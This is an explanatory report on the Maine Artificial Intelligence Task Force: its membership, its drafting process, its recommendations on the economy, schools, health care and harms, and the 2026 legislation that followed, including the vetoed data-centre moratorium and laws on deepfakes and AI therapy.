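# The Maine Artificial Intelligence Task Force: its recommendations and what the State did with them

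## How the Task Force was set up and reached its recommendations

The Maine Artificial Intelligence Task Force was a 21-member body that advised the Governor and Legislature on artificial intelligence (AI). Governor Janet Mills created it by executive order on 20 December 2024. Its members came from state agencies, the Legislature, public colleges, business, labour and advocacy groups. They first met in January 2025 and delivered their report at the end of that October, with more than thirty recommendations on the economy, jobs, schools, health care, harmful uses of AI and the running of government. The Task Force could not make rules or spend public money on its proposals, so each one needed an agency, the Legislature or an outside partner to act on it.

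In 2023, before the Task Force existed, the Office of Information Technology (MaineIT), which runs technology for state agencies, paused their use of generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video. Senator Nicole Grohoski had tried to create a state AI commission by statute. Her bill would also have barred the State from funding or using AI in decision-making unless the software met ethical, legal and safety standards. The Legislative Council, the panel of leaders that screens bills for the second session, refused to admit the bill by a vote of 4 to 6, according to the Maine Senate's *Sen. Grohoski appointed to the Maine Artificial Intelligence Task Force*. Mills's later order was milder. It created a temporary body to study AI and put no limits on the State's own use of it. Grohoski took one of the seats.

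### The order and its three charges

Mills gave the Task Force three charges in the Maine Office of the Governor's *An Order Establishing the Maine Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2024). The first was to recommend ways to prepare the economy and workforce for AI's likely opportunities and risks. The second was to recommend protections for residents against harmful uses, on matters such as data privacy, biased datasets and disclosure of AI use. The third was to look for the most promising uses of AI in state agencies, quasi-state agencies and towns, which often have too few staff for the work. The Task Force had to submit a public report to the Governor and Legislature by 31 October 2025.

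Task Force members served without pay. The Governor's Office of Policy Innovation and the Future (GOPIF) and MaineIT had to supply staff "within existing resources", though they could ask other agencies and private bodies for help. The Maine AI Task Force's *Full Report Draft* (2025), dated 22 October, names two staff members, both from GOPIF.

According to the same draft, Maine's Task Force stood out for its wide scope. About half the states had similar bodies by the end of 2024, and the draft says most of those looked only at state government's own operations. It has a source for the number of bodies but none for their scope, and at least three states fit the claim badly. The governors of Massachusetts and Rhode Island set up AI task forces in February 2024 and asked them to study private industry as well as government. Wisconsin's task force began meeting in October 2023, fourteen months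 before Mills signed her order, and its action plan covered education, government, workforce and economic development, as WisBusiness reported in *AI task force issues action plan, holds final meeting*. Of the Maine Task Force's charges, only the protection of residents has no counterpart among those four areas. Maine may well have had a broader remit than most states, but it was not the only state with a broad one, and others started earlier.

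Amy Pechacek, who headed Wisconsin's Department of Workforce Development, said that officials there would use the recommendations in preparing the next two-year state budget. Mills's order for Maine sets out no steps after the delivery of the report.

### Members and advisers

Nine of the 21 seats went to the heads of state agencies and public institutions or their designees. They were the commissioners of labor, economic and community development, administrative and financial services, education, and health and human services; the director of GOPIF; and the leaders of the University of Maine System, the Maine Community College System and the Maine Technology Institute. The first six were part of the Governor's administration. The people who would have to carry out much of the advice therefore helped write it, and they may have had a reason to keep it undemanding.

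Four seats went to legislators. The President of the Senate and the Speaker of the House each picked two, one from each of the two largest parties: Senators Grohoski and James Libby, and Representatives Dan Sayre and Mathew McIntyre.

The remaining eight members came from outside state government. Jay Brenchick, who runs economic development for the city of Auburn, held the municipal seat. Sam Boss of the Maine AFL-CIO, the state's labour federation, represented workers. Molly Curren Rowles of the ACLU of Maine held the civil rights seat, and John Brautigam of Legal Services for Maine's Elders represented consumers. JJ Rouhana of the retailer L.L.Bean represented large employers, Michael Odokara-Okigbo of ESM Global/NKENNE represented small businesses, and Chris Mallett of Northeastern University's Roux Institute represented entrepreneurs. The last seat was for a leader from a health care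 organisation.

That seat went to Mary Dickinson, chief scientific officer of the Jackson Laboratory, a biomedical research institute. Mills made her co-chair alongside David Daigler, president of the Maine Community College System. Dickinson leads research rather than patient care, so the hospitals' view came from an adviser and guest speakers. The adviser was the chief information officer of MaineHealth, a large hospital system, where six of the 33 guest speakers thanked in the October draft also worked. Classroom teachers had no seat either, though a few from Maine high schools were among the speakers.

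A separate Technical Advisory Committee informed the members. Sources disagree on its size because the order and the final roster differ. Mills's order lists ten seats, including the Attorney General, the state's chief information officer and the director of MaineIT's AI Center of Excellence. The roster on the Maine AI Task Force's website lists eleven people. It has no Center of Excellence director, but adds an expert in science and mathematics education and one in health care innovation. The order let the co-chairs appoint extra experts. The Governor's announcement of the report, the State of Maine's *Task Force Releases Report on Artificial Intelligence in Maine*, gives the size as ten, which matches the order but not the roster.

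### Open meetings without a right to records

In her order, Mills exempted the Task Force's records, proceedings and deliberations from the Freedom of Access Act, Maine's public-records and open-meetings law, and asked for openness only "to the extent practical". Still, the Task Force held 12 public meetings, recorded them, and posted the recordings and papers on its website.

The Task Force was much more open than the order required. Anyone can still watch members argue over a recommendation or compare the September slides with the October text. But this openness was voluntary, and the Task Force chose its limits. Reporters could not use the Act to demand members' emails or subgroup notes from the Task Force. The October draft describes the 12 full meetings as open and recorded, but it contains no such statement about the subgroup sessions, where members first worked out the recommendations.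 The public record therefore shows clearly what changed between versions but gives little evidence of who wanted the changes.

### From six topics to a draft

The first two meetings, on 31 January and 14 February 2025, were introductory. To prepare members for the second, staff gave them the Maine AI Task Force's *Pre-Meeting Preparation for Friday, February 14, 2025* (2025), which covered the basics of AI and the work of other states' task forces. Over the next ten days staff surveyed members and advisers, and six topics emerged as priorities: the economy, the workforce, education, health care, the public sector and potential harms. Four of these restate the order's charges, which do not name education or health care.

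From March to July, the Task Force held a meeting on each topic. Six subgroups, one per topic, met in parallel two or three times each and drafted recommendations for the full Task Force. It then turned the subgroups' lists into a report over four final meetings, on 5 and 26 September and 8 and 24 October.

Slides that the Maine AI Task Force (2025) used on 26 September show roughly how members agreed on a text. Staff listed each gap that members had found on 5 September next to the edit that addressed it, then asked, "Can you live with the edited recommendations as they currently stand?" Asking members only what they can tolerate suits a group that included both the ACLU and L.L.Bean, but it also tends to favour wording that nobody objects to.

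The autumn timetable was tight. The whole group first discussed the subgroups' draft recommendations on the economy and on harms on 26 September, with half an hour on the agenda for each. Three days later staff had the Maine AI Task Force's *Draft recommendations for public comment* (2025) ready. The comment form, the Maine AI Task Force's *Maine Artificial Intelligence Task Force Recommendations* (2025), closed at 5 p.m. on 7 October. Staff then had 21 hours to digest the last comments before the next meeting, though the final meeting was another two weeks away.

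### What the public surveys can bear

The Task Force asked for public views twice. The first survey ran from April to June 2025 and drew 65 responses, mostly from Cumberland, York and Penobscot counties. Nearly three quarters of respondents called themselves very familiar with AI, just under half used it daily, and only six never used it. They saw the most promise in education, business, government services, and environment and energy. Their worries included lost jobs, biased systems, and AI's effects on the electricity grid and on learning.

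The second survey ran from 30 September to 7 October and received 48 responses to the draft recommendations. Respondents commented most on education, followed by the economy and harms.

The two surveys drew 65 and 48 replies in a state of about 1.4 million people. Respondents chose to take part, and those in the first survey knew AI unusually well, so neither survey can measure what Mainers think. The replies can reasonably be used to find concerns that members had missed. The October draft's summary of the second survey is weak even for that purpose, because it ranks topics by how much comment they drew and omits whether the comments were for or against. The letter at the front of the draft from the co-chairs, Daigler and Dickinson, is more informative. They wrote that public input had urged caution about AI's effects on children's mental health, learning and cognitive development, about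 disruption to jobs, and about the energy and water that data centres use.

### How the wording moved

The record shows that staff made the early September edits in response to members' comments. Members said on 5 September that the workforce section needed more on workers' own input, and staff added it. Members also found it unclear what state agencies were supposed to do, so staff made the vague recommendation usable by explicitly calling for each agency to plan for AI.

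Later changes, however, made two recommendations less specific. In the September slides, the Maine AI Task Force proposed that the Legislature consider a broad "statement of intent" to tell courts how existing Maine law applies to AI. By 22 October, the recommendation was to "consider ways" of affirming this to courts. The statement was now one option, and the Legislature, the Attorney General's Office or state agencies could write it. An economic recommendation to produce training datasets for Maine's promising industries became a recommendation to pursue new opportunities that "broaden prosperity and create good jobs", and the datasets were moved to the explanatory text. The published papers contain no explanation for either change.

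The wording of one education recommendation was still changing in October. In September, the recommendation was to "trial" AI tools that might improve learning. The summary in the October draft uses "explore" instead, but the heading in the body still uses "trial" and the text beneath it calls for pilots. Someone had apparently softened the summary but not yet the rest. The public's caution about AI in schools would explain the edit, though nothing in the record confirms it.

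### Thirty-three or thirty-four

The October draft has 33 recommendations, labelled by topic: six on the economy (A1 to A6), six on the workforce (B), five on education (C), four on health care (D), six on harms (E) and six on the public sector (F). Early press coverage of the final report also gave the number as 33, but the State of Maine's announcement gives it as 34.

There are two plausible explanations. The count of 34 could date from before September, when the education list had a sixth item and staff moved its recommendation on AI literacy (the ability to recognise AI, use it safely and judge what it produces) to a section that cut across topics. Or the Task Force may have added a recommendation after 22 October, which seems more likely. According to the Governor's announcement, the Task Force recommended "deeper dialogue at the local level" on AI in schools, but none of the draft's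 five education recommendations is about that. A few days after the report came out, Maine DOE's *Governor’s AI Task Force Education Recommendations Prioritize Innovation, Safety, and Student Well-Being* (2025) also described student privacy, safety and well-being as central to the recommendations, while the draft's education list gives them less emphasis. A new sixth education recommendation, C6, would explain both differences, though this is an inference from how officials described the final report.

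### Judging a recommendation

The Task Force had no power of its own, so the value of a recommendation depended on what others could do with it. The four recommendations below come from the October draft, each with whatever the draft specifies about who acts, what they do, by when, and with what money.

| Recommendation | Who acts | What they do | By when | With what money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
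| F1, AI as a priority across agencies | Each cabinet agency | Write a plan for AI's effects on the people it serves and for its own use of new technology | No date | None named |
| E5, public AI literacy campaign | "The State" | Run a campaign in several media and languages, through libraries, clinics and similar groups | Within about a year, from the closing chapter | None named |
| E6, monitoring of AI's risks | State agencies, with an unnamed central office to coordinate | Report regularly to the Governor, Legislature and public | No date | "The resources to do so", with no sum |
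| A4, access to advanced computing | "Maine" | Explore ways to lower the cost for young companies | No date | Partnerships or incentives, as possibilities |

F1 does best, but it answers only two of the four questions. The draft usually assigns actions to "the State" or "Maine", and its usual verbs are "explore" and "consider". No recommendation has a cost estimate or a calendar deadline. The closing chapter lists first steps for the next year and makes a general appeal for funding from state budgets, federal funds, business and philanthropy.

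The recommendations were deliberately general. On 26 September, staff asked members whether the recommendations were at the right level for a report meant to guide state policy "without being overly detailed or prescriptive". The members were part-time volunteers, and AI was changing so quickly that a programme design fixed in October might have been out of date by spring. Legislators and agencies also tend to want room to write their own bills and budgets.

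The defence is stronger for leaving open what should be done than for leaving open who should do it or when. Naming the department that should run a literacy campaign does not tie anyone to a design. The Task Force also had chances to work out these details. At the same September meeting, members had 90 minutes to discuss which recommendations had to come first and which were ready to start, and their homework was to consider what part their own organisations might play. Staff also planned an appendix that would sort the recommendations into short, medium and long term. The October draft has no such appendix, so an official using it would have had to do the sorting again.

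## Preparing the economy, workers, schools and health care

Of the 33 recommendations in the October draft, 21 fall under the first of the Task Force's three charges, preparing the economy and workforce for AI. The draft includes education and health care under this charge. Many of the 21 would have the State do more of what it already does, while a smaller number would introduce changes, including one on data centres. By spring 2026, data centres had become the subject of a bill, a veto and a new state council.

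### Small firms and public data

The Maine AI Task Force wrote that small and mid-sized firms struggle most to adopt AI because they often lack the skills, infrastructure and secure ways of handling data. It mainly recommended expanding existing help. For example, the Maine Technology Institute had recently begun teaching entrepreneurs AI skills that suit their businesses. Start-ups that want to train their own models also have to pay for computing power, so the Task Force suggested computers that several firms and public agencies could share.

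A newer proposal was for the State to encourage open public datasets that are "AI-ready", meaning cleaned, stripped of personal details and kept up to date. The datasets would cover areas where Maine has strengths or pressing problems, in the hope of attracting companies that need training data. As evidence, the draft cites a survey in which more than half of venture capital investors named good data as the factor most likely to make a start-up stand out.

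That evidence only partly supports the plan. Data gives a company an advantage when its rivals lack it, but a firm in Boston can download an open dataset as easily as one in Bangor. The Task Force recognised this problem and asked for "structures that ensure benefits of such innovation accrue to Maine", but it didn't describe any. Licence terms that favour Maine firms might work, but they would make the data less open.

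The Task Force also wanted the rules for businesses that adopt AI tools to be predictable and introduced gradually, with long lead times and plenty of consultation. It was thinking of software, but a data centre developer soon had reason to want the same predictability.

### Job losses without a closed plant

Some of Maine's re-employment programmes are designed for particular places, and they suit cases like the Androscoggin Mill in Jay. The mill, which had accounted for about 22 percent of the town's tax base, closed in 2023 after years of trouble, with the loss of hundreds of jobs, according to the Maine Governor's Office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. When a mill closes, its workers lose their jobs at about the same time, so officials know whom to contact and can bring advisers and courses to the town.

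Suppose instead that AI takes over most of what bookkeepers do. A firm in Portland does not replace one who retires, a clinic in Aroostook County cuts another's hours, and a chain of shops lets three go. No employer cuts enough jobs to attract attention, so aid that depends on a closure never starts. A course in any one town would reach few of those affected. Mill workers can usually look for the same work with another employer, but this is harder for bookkeepers because demand for them is falling everywhere at once. Unlike the mill workers, though, they live in a local economy that is still intact and may have other jobs.

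Aid for these workers would have to be based on the jobs they held, with courses available in every county and advisers who know which related occupations are still hiring. The October draft identifies the mismatch and asks the State to prepare for "distributed, occupation-specific disruptions", but it does not settle who would be eligible for aid.

The recommendation to track AI's effects on jobs as they happen is also more important than it may seem, because without a closure to draw attention to these losses, the State has to find them in its data. The Task Force proposed new measures of job disruption and wages, which officials would share with workers and employers and senior policymakers would discuss regularly. It conceded that existing data gave an incomplete picture. Even with better data, it would be hard to tell what caused a loss, especially in a small state. A fall of a few hundred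 jobs in one occupation could come from AI, a weak economy or a single company moving its back office. The measures would be most useful for showing officials when to ask employers what had happened.

The Task Force cited other states as examples of how to do more with existing services. Indiana uses AI to make recommendations to people who file for unemployment, based on their work histories, and New Jersey uses it to translate documents for workers. In early 2026, Mills asked the Legislature to fund job-training grants as part of a wider budget request.

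### Schools

The best argument for the Task Force's recommendations on teaching is that students were already using AI. According to the October draft, one in four American teenagers reported using ChatGPT for schoolwork, up from just over one in ten a year earlier. The Task Force wanted training to be available to every teacher in Maine, building on guidance that the Department of Education had already written. It also wanted the department, the colleges that train teachers and their accrediting bodies to agree on what new teachers should know about AI. It wanted every student to graduate with AI literacy, including some knowledge of how the tools work.

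Unlike the measures above, the fifth education recommendation, for trials of tools that might improve learning, requires a school to use AI in its lessons. The public's worries about children's mental health and cognitive development therefore apply directly to it. The Task Force's models were Iowa and Louisiana, which had introduced AI reading tools in public elementary schools at little or no cost to districts, and Indiana, which gave districts grants in 2023–24 to try a platform of their choice.

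A good trial could answer some of those worries by testing whether children read better and whether they still do once the tool is gone. The draft includes no such test, no comparison group, no measure of well-being and no condition for stopping. It also directs the trials towards poorer and rural districts, students with learning difficulties and schools with many pupils who are still learning English. Those children may have the most to gain from extra help, but they would also be the first hurt by a harmful tool, and their schools may be the least able to notice. The Task Force listed AI's effects on children's cognitive development as a subject for study, but it did so under its separate charge on harms and did not connect it to the trials.

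### Rural health care

The most ambitious health recommendation was to make Maine a national test site for AI in rural medicine. Rural hospitals would try new tools with help on technology, data and project management, and the State would adapt its regulations and payment rules to accommodate them. The Task Force based the idea on a partnership led from Duke University, in which large health systems give smaller rural centres technical support and share what they learn.

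The case for doing this in Maine is that AI programs that estimate a patient's risk use patterns in the records of earlier patients, and many of those records come from large urban populations. Maine's patients are older and more rural. They may have more conditions at once, or reach a doctor later because the doctor is far away, so the same test result can mean something different for them. A tool that is accurate in a city hospital may therefore misjudge risk in Maine. A small hospital sees too few patients to detect the error alone, but several hospitals could detect it by pooling their results.

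Old record systems are also an obstacle, because most clinics get AI tools through the software that holds their patient records. MaineHealth's automatic note-taking, for instance, works inside its main records platform. Many independent hospitals and community health centres use older or more limited systems, so they can wait years for tools that larger providers already have. The test site can therefore succeed only if the recommendation to upgrade their technology is carried out. Otherwise, the State would learn least about the clinics it most wants to help, because it would test rural AI mainly in the places best equipped for it.

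*Maine to explore the role of AI in rural healthcare* (Bader, 2026) reported in August 2026 on a $200 million state proposal that included a role for AI. It gave few details of the work or the kinds of AI the State would pursue, so the $200 million should not be taken as the size of an AI programme. It is unclear whether the proposal draws on the Task Force. The subject matches, and the commissioner of health and human services had a seat on the Task Force, but the troubles of rural hospitals were reason enough for such a plan. Money for demonstration sites, data on rural patients or new record systems at small clinics would be stronger evidence of a connection.

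### A playbook for data centres

The last of the six economic recommendations concerns data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. The Task Force advised the State to forecast AI's demand for energy and broadband, and to consider grid connections, the choice of sites and protection for the households and businesses that pay electricity bills. It also asked for an assessment of water needs and a "playbook" for responding to developers. The closing chapter scheduled this work to start within the following year. The draft does not suggest a pause on building data centres.

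JGT2 Redevelopment was already planning a $550 million data centre at the Jay mill, and another developer had proposed one in Sanford, in the south of the state. Earlier proposals in Wiscasset and Lewiston had failed. The technology company LiquidCool Solutions had an agreement for 24 megawatts of power at the former Loring Air Force Base in the far north, in addition to the two megawatts its building already had, according to The County's *Maine's proposed data center ban could restrict facility planned at Loring*.

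The Legislature took up the issue through LD (Legislative Document) 307, sponsored by Representative Melanie Sachs, a Freeport Democrat who chaired the energy committee. The bill began as a placeholder, and in March 2026 the committee produced two rival versions. The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, whose terms match the bill that reached Mills, would have barred towns and state agencies from accepting applications or issuing permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more before 1 November 2027. Connecticut Public's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026) gives the ban's length as 18 months, but the bill states only an end date. Most laws from that session took effect in late July, so the ban would probably have lasted about 15 months.

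The same bill created a council to study data centres. One of the council's tasks was to work out who does what when a developer approaches the State, which is close to the playbook that the Task Force had requested. In its testimony, the Maine Department of Energy Resources listed ratepayer protection and responsible siting among the issues that the Task Force had identified for further study. It added that the Task Force's work "wasn't a deep dive" into energy, which is fair, since the subject takes up only two paragraphs of the October draft.

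The rival version, the Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "B" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307*, had the same end date but let developers apply for an exemption. The Public Utilities Commission, which regulates electricity companies, would decide each application. An applicant had to control the site, show that the grid had enough capacity without upgrades that ratepayers would pay for, and prove that it could finance and build the project. The commission also had to find that the data centre would not materially raise electricity costs or harm local water supplies.

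| | LD 307 as passed | Rival committee version | Mills's later order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on data centres of 20 megawatts or more | Until 1 November 2027 | Until 1 November 2027, with exemptions | None |
| Effect on the Jay project | Blocked | Could apply for an exemption | Free to seek permits |
| Council's report due | 1 February 2027 | 1 February 2027 | 29 January 2027 |
| Council must offer guidance to towns | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
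| Council must consider nondisclosure agreements | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Money | $95,000 | $296,608, mostly for reviewing exemptions | None named |

### The votes and the veto

On 14 April 2026 the House voted 79 to 62 to enact the bill, and the Senate followed with a vote of 21 to 13, the Sun Journal reported. Neither majority reached the two-thirds needed to override a veto. Legislators had rejected an exemption for Jay.

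Mills vetoed the bill on 24 April. In a letter to legislators, the Maine Governor's Office (2026) called a moratorium "appropriate", given the effects of very large data centres on the environment and electricity rates in other states. But Mills objected to the lack of an exemption for Jay, and wrote that she would have signed the bill with one. By her account, the town had worked on its data centre project for two years, and the project was expected to create more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent ones and substantial property tax revenue. It would reuse the mill's buildings, water and electrical equipment, which she thought would avoid the harms the bill was meant to prevent. She also noted that any data centre would still have to meet existing environmental and grid rules.

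Some opponents of the moratorium had objections beyond its effect on Jay. The Maine State Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. On 29 April, Representative Billy Bob Faulkingham, a Republican, argued in the House that data centres mattered for the economy and national security. The House voted 72 to 65 that day to override the veto, about 20 votes short of the number needed.

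Budion (2026), in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*, reported the other side of that debate. Representative Daniel Ankeles warned of damage to electric bills, the grid and fresh water. Sachs said that some of the permits Mills cited for the Jay data centre were for an earlier project and that others had not been issued. The energy committee had asked for proof that the data centre would use little water and energy and had received none. Sachs also said that town officials learned of the data centre only after she introduced her bill, which is hard to reconcile with two years of work on it. The town supported the data centre by at least late March, when the Jay Select Board voted to prepare a letter to Mills backing an exemption.

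Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026) reported that Sachs also accused Mills of rejecting her own Task Force's advice by vetoing the bill. The charge is only partly right. The Task Force had recommended a plan for data centres, and the veto blocked the council that would have written one, but Mills had already promised to create a similar council. The Task Force had not recommended a moratorium, and its advice on predictable rules arguably weighed against one, since the ban would have stopped a project already under contract.

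Still, the best argument for the pause is that a playbook is of little use to projects that get their permits before anyone has written it. The rival version of LD 307 came closest to meeting both concerns. It would have let the Jay project proceed if the developer produced much of the evidence that Sachs said she could not get.

### What happened to Jay and the playbook

Seven weeks after the veto, the Jay project stalled anyway because the company due to operate the data centre had pulled out, as NHPR's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026) reported on 12 June. The company was Sentinel Data Centers, according to Maine Morning Star's *Jay data center on hold indefinitely as company backs out* (2026), in which Sachs called the promised benefits "overstated at best". Tony McDonald, the developer, told Site Selection in *Maine Shutdown 2.0* that a good project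 had been "caught up in hysteria".

Sentinel's exit shows that the project was less secure in April than Mills's letter implied, though it leaves open whether the jobs would have come. The plan may also have returned. On 11 November the *Sentinel* page of Baxtel, an industry directory, carried news that JGT2 had revived the plan with Sentinel and applied for an amended site permit and an air emissions licence.

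Mills (2026) created her council in *Executive Order 5* on 29 April, the day the override failed. In the order, she also told the energy department to work with the Public Utilities Commission on protecting ratepayers "as soon as possible", so that data centres bear the full costs they create. The department wrote to the commission on 20 May, and the commission opened a case to gather information, according to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council. The council's 17 members include two Task Force members (the director of GOPIF and the commissioner of economic development) and one of the Task Force's technical advisers. The council began meeting in June and held two public listening sessions.

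Meanwhile, towns had to manage without guidance. Turman (2026), in *Brewer hired a contractor to help write its data center rules*, found from city records that officials in Brewer, a small city next to Bangor, planned for months around a single $1.5 billion project while telling residents that they were not negotiating with developers. The city's contractor was to help write the rules and persuade residents to support them. The rules would have made it easier for large data centres to move in, but Brewer put them on hold at the end of November. Mills's order left out some of the tasks that LD 307 gave its council, including guidance for towns and a review of secrecy agreements.

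The council published its own draft for public comment in the first week of December 2026. It called for thorough protections against data centres, covering the environment, energy and the economy (Budion, 2026, *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections*). The proposed rules would remove several incentives that developers often seek (Shepherd, 2026, *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do*). Mills had already signed a separate bill in April, LD 713, that excludes data centre projects from the State's business development tax incentives. The council's final report is due on 29 January 2027. Mills will have left office by then because of term limits, so her successor and a new Legislature will decide what to do with it.

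## Protecting residents from harmful uses of AI

Six recommendations in the October draft address the Task Force's second charge, to protect residents from harmful uses of AI. The first two sort harms into those the State should act on now and those it should study first. In 2026 the Legislature departed from that order, passing laws on topics from both lists while other bills on both failed.

### Which harms could not wait

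The Maine AI Task Force called for immediate action only where the harm was apparent, the response was clear and existing protection was lacking. Four topics met these conditions. The first was elections, where Maine law did not require plain disclosure of artificial or altered content, while many other states had laws on deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that falsely show a person saying or doing something). The second was consumer protection, where the Task Force wanted to stop AI output from misleading, manipulating or harming people, especially in commerce, finance and health care. The other two were malicious deepfakes, including cloned voices and sexual images, and the security of the State's own computer systems.

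The six topics on the study list were health care licensing, AI agents that act with little supervision, data privacy, bias, creative work and the protection of children. The Task Force thought that in these areas the harm was still emerging, the right response was unclear or the effects would be very broad.

In the summer of 2025, a man in Maine used AI to turn photographs of children at a soccer game into sexually explicit images. Police knew who he was and what he was doing but could not charge him under Maine law, News From The States reported. The remedy was to widen an existing crime to cover such images. The October draft cites a California law that had already closed the same gap.

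Companion chatbots, which talk to users as a friend or partner might, are on the study list, where the draft mentions children's exposure to "inappropriate relationships" online. Study was a reasonable choice because, although the harm could be grave for a suicidal teenager, the remedy is open to argument. A state could keep everyone under 18 away from such chatbots, ban particular features or make companies submit to audits. Most of these rules would need some way to tell a child from an adult.

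The sorting works better for single cases than for whole topics. "Protections for children" includes both AI's effects on cognitive development, which may take years to measure, and the exploitation of children's private information, which a law could restrict much sooner. The draft also recommends that the State start the studies within about a year, but it doesn't specify who should do them or when they should be finished. A topic on the study list could therefore wait until a legislator filed a bill. The State of Maine announcement further blurred the distinction between the two lists by describing protections for consumers, children and creative industries together as matters to explore.

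### Two laws from before the report

Mills signed two AI laws in June 2025, four months before the Task Force reported. Representative Amy Kuhn, a Falmouth Democrat who co-chairs the Judiciary Committee, sponsored both.

LD 1727 requires a business to give consumers a "clear and conspicuous" notice that they are not dealing with a human being, but only if its chatbot or other computer technology might lead a reasonable consumer to believe that they are, according to the text in the Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025). A breach violates the Maine Unfair Trade Practices Act, which the Attorney General enforces, according to the Maine House Democrats' *Governor signs Kuhn legislation to protect Mainers from deceptive artificial intelligence*. The law took effect in September 2025.

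LD 1727 covers only part of what the Task Force wanted for consumers. If a shop's chatbot discloses that it is software but then gives a customer a false refund policy, the shop has still complied with LD 1727, and the customer has to rely on general consumer law.

LD 1944 extended Maine's "revenge porn" statute, which bans sharing intimate images without consent, to AI-made images. Victims can also use such images as grounds for a court order protecting them from abuse or harassment. The bill also covered threats to share the images, according to BillTrack50 (2025), a legislative tracking service. The crime requires an intent to harass, torment or threaten, and carries a maximum of just under a year in jail and a $2,000 fine, according to Recording Law's *Maine AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026). But the law did not classify AI-made sexual images of children as child sexual abuse material,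 which has its own chapter of the criminal code.

### The bills of 2026

The 2026 session produced a bill for most of the Task Force's topics, though the Task Force did not necessarily prompt them. Maine numbers its bills in sequence, so LD 517, LD 524 and LD 1822 all existed before LD 1944, which became law in June 2025. The report may have helped those three advance, but it cannot have prompted them. Recording Law writes that many of the session's AI bills "directly reflect" the recommendations, but it does not link any bill to a particular recommendation. The table matches bills to recommendations by subject only.

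| Topic | Task Force's advice | Bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election deception | Act now | LD 517, labels on AI-altered political ads | Law, signed in March 2026 |
| Deepfakes | Act now | LD 524, AI-made child sexual abuse material | Law, in force from 16 April 2026 |
| Health care licensing | Study first | LD 2082, AI in therapy | Law, signed on 13 April 2026 |
| Children | Study first | LD 2162, human-like chatbots | Died on 29 April 2026, when the Legislature adjourned |
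| Data privacy | Study first | LD 1822, limits on companies' use of personal data | Died when the chambers disagreed |

LD 524, also Kuhn's bill, closed the gap that the soccer case had exposed. The Maine Legislature's *Disposition of bills and summaries of all laws enacted or finally passed* (2026) describes two kinds of image that the law now covers. The first is an image created or altered so that it appears to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct, as the soccer pictures did. The second appears to show a minor who may not exist, and for these images prosecutors must also prove legal obscenity. Maine probably added this requirement because the US Supreme Court in 2002 struck down a federal ban that covered such computer-made images without requiring that they be obscene. LD 524 won unanimous bipartisan support in an early vote and took effect at once as an emergency measure.

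A resolve that became law in January 2026 required the Maine Arts Commission to study efforts elsewhere to protect artists from copyright infringement by AI companies and users, according to BillSponsor's *Maine House Bill 109* (2026).

### Political ads and the price of an audience

LD 517 requires campaigns and political action committees to label ads that contain AI-made or AI-altered material. Kuhn, its sponsor, argued that such ads deceive voters and create distrust in elections. Central Maine (2026) illustrated the bill's purpose with an ad that the National Republican Senatorial Committee ran in early 2026, in which an AI-made imitation of Mills promoted a "Janet Mills collection" in a department store. The bill advanced through both chambers largely along party lines, and the law tracker Ungovr dates the bill to 23 March.

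The law may not apply to the ad used to illustrate it. Central Maine described the bill as covering state and local elections, and Mills was then running for the US Senate. The law also exempts satire and parody. Where it does apply, viewers learn from the label that someone has manipulated the sound or pictures, but not which part is false.

The Task Force also worried that many of Maine's election rules take effect only when someone spends enough money. It gave the example of ballot question committees, a legal category for groups that try to influence a referendum and raise or spend more than $5,000.

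In a hypothetical example, a group spends $4,000 against a referendum. If each leaflet costs 50 cents to print and post, the group reaches 8,000 households. If AI instead writes the messages, tailors them to each reader and picks the recipients, and delivery costs one cent each, the same $4,000 buys 400,000 messages in a state of about 1.4 million people. The problem is that both campaigns stay below $5,000, although the second sends fifty times as many messages.

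The Task Force advised against relying on spending alone but did not propose a replacement. One alternative, counting the people a campaign reaches, would cover low-budget campaigns. But it could also cover a volunteer whose homemade video happens to spread, and regulators can check spending more easily than audience size. LD 517 has a similar weakness. As Recording Law described the bill in March, it caps the fine at 500 percent of what the campaign spent on the ad, so a deepfake that cost $300 to make and send could bring a fine of at most $1,500, however many voters saw it.

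### Therapy, companions and personal data

In LD 2082, the Legislature acted on a topic that the Task Force wanted to study. The law bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional provides it. Offering AI therapy without a licensed professional is an unfair trade practice. Licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative work and to supplement their own care, within the scope of their licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Another firm, Orrick, notes that the law exempts approved research, as well as tools that certain federal health agencies have authorised.

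Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) gives 29 July as the date the law took effect. Orrick gives 14 July, but the later date fits the usual rule that laws take effect 90 days after the Legislature adjourns, and it adjourned on 29 April. Maine was one of five states to pass such a law in 2026, after Illinois and Nevada in 2025, and most of them relied on their existing power to license therapists. That made AI therapy easier to regulate than the Task Force's sorting of topics implied. Maine's health licensing statutes are written for human providers, and the State has not resolved the Task Force's harder question of how to safely approve AI tools that do some of a provider's work. LD 2082 keeps a professional in charge of therapy but does not create a way to approve other tools.

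LD 2162, a bill to protect children from companion chatbots, would have barred companies from giving minors access to chatbots that simulate emotions or try to form emotional relationships. Companies would also have had to limit the data they kept and detect users who said they meant to harm themselves or others. The Attorney General, minors and their guardians could have sued over violations, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

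The bill had eight Democratic sponsors and one Republican. It died in the Senate's possession when the Legislature adjourned on 29 April, according to LegiScan's *ME LD2162* (2026). It would have cost the State money, and such bills often fail. Only about 26 percent of those that reached the appropriations table, where bills wait for funding, became law in that two-year Legislature, according to *The bills lawmakers quietly killed during Maine's latest legislative session* (Davis, 2026).

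The Maine Legislature's *Fiscal Note for Bill as Amended by Committee Amendment* put the cost of one version of the bill at $437,081 in the 2027–28 budget year. A second fiscal note put the cost of another version at $732,336, including a state lawyer with expertise in AI. Neither version would have cost the State's General Fund anything before July 2027. LD 524 needed only about $55,000.

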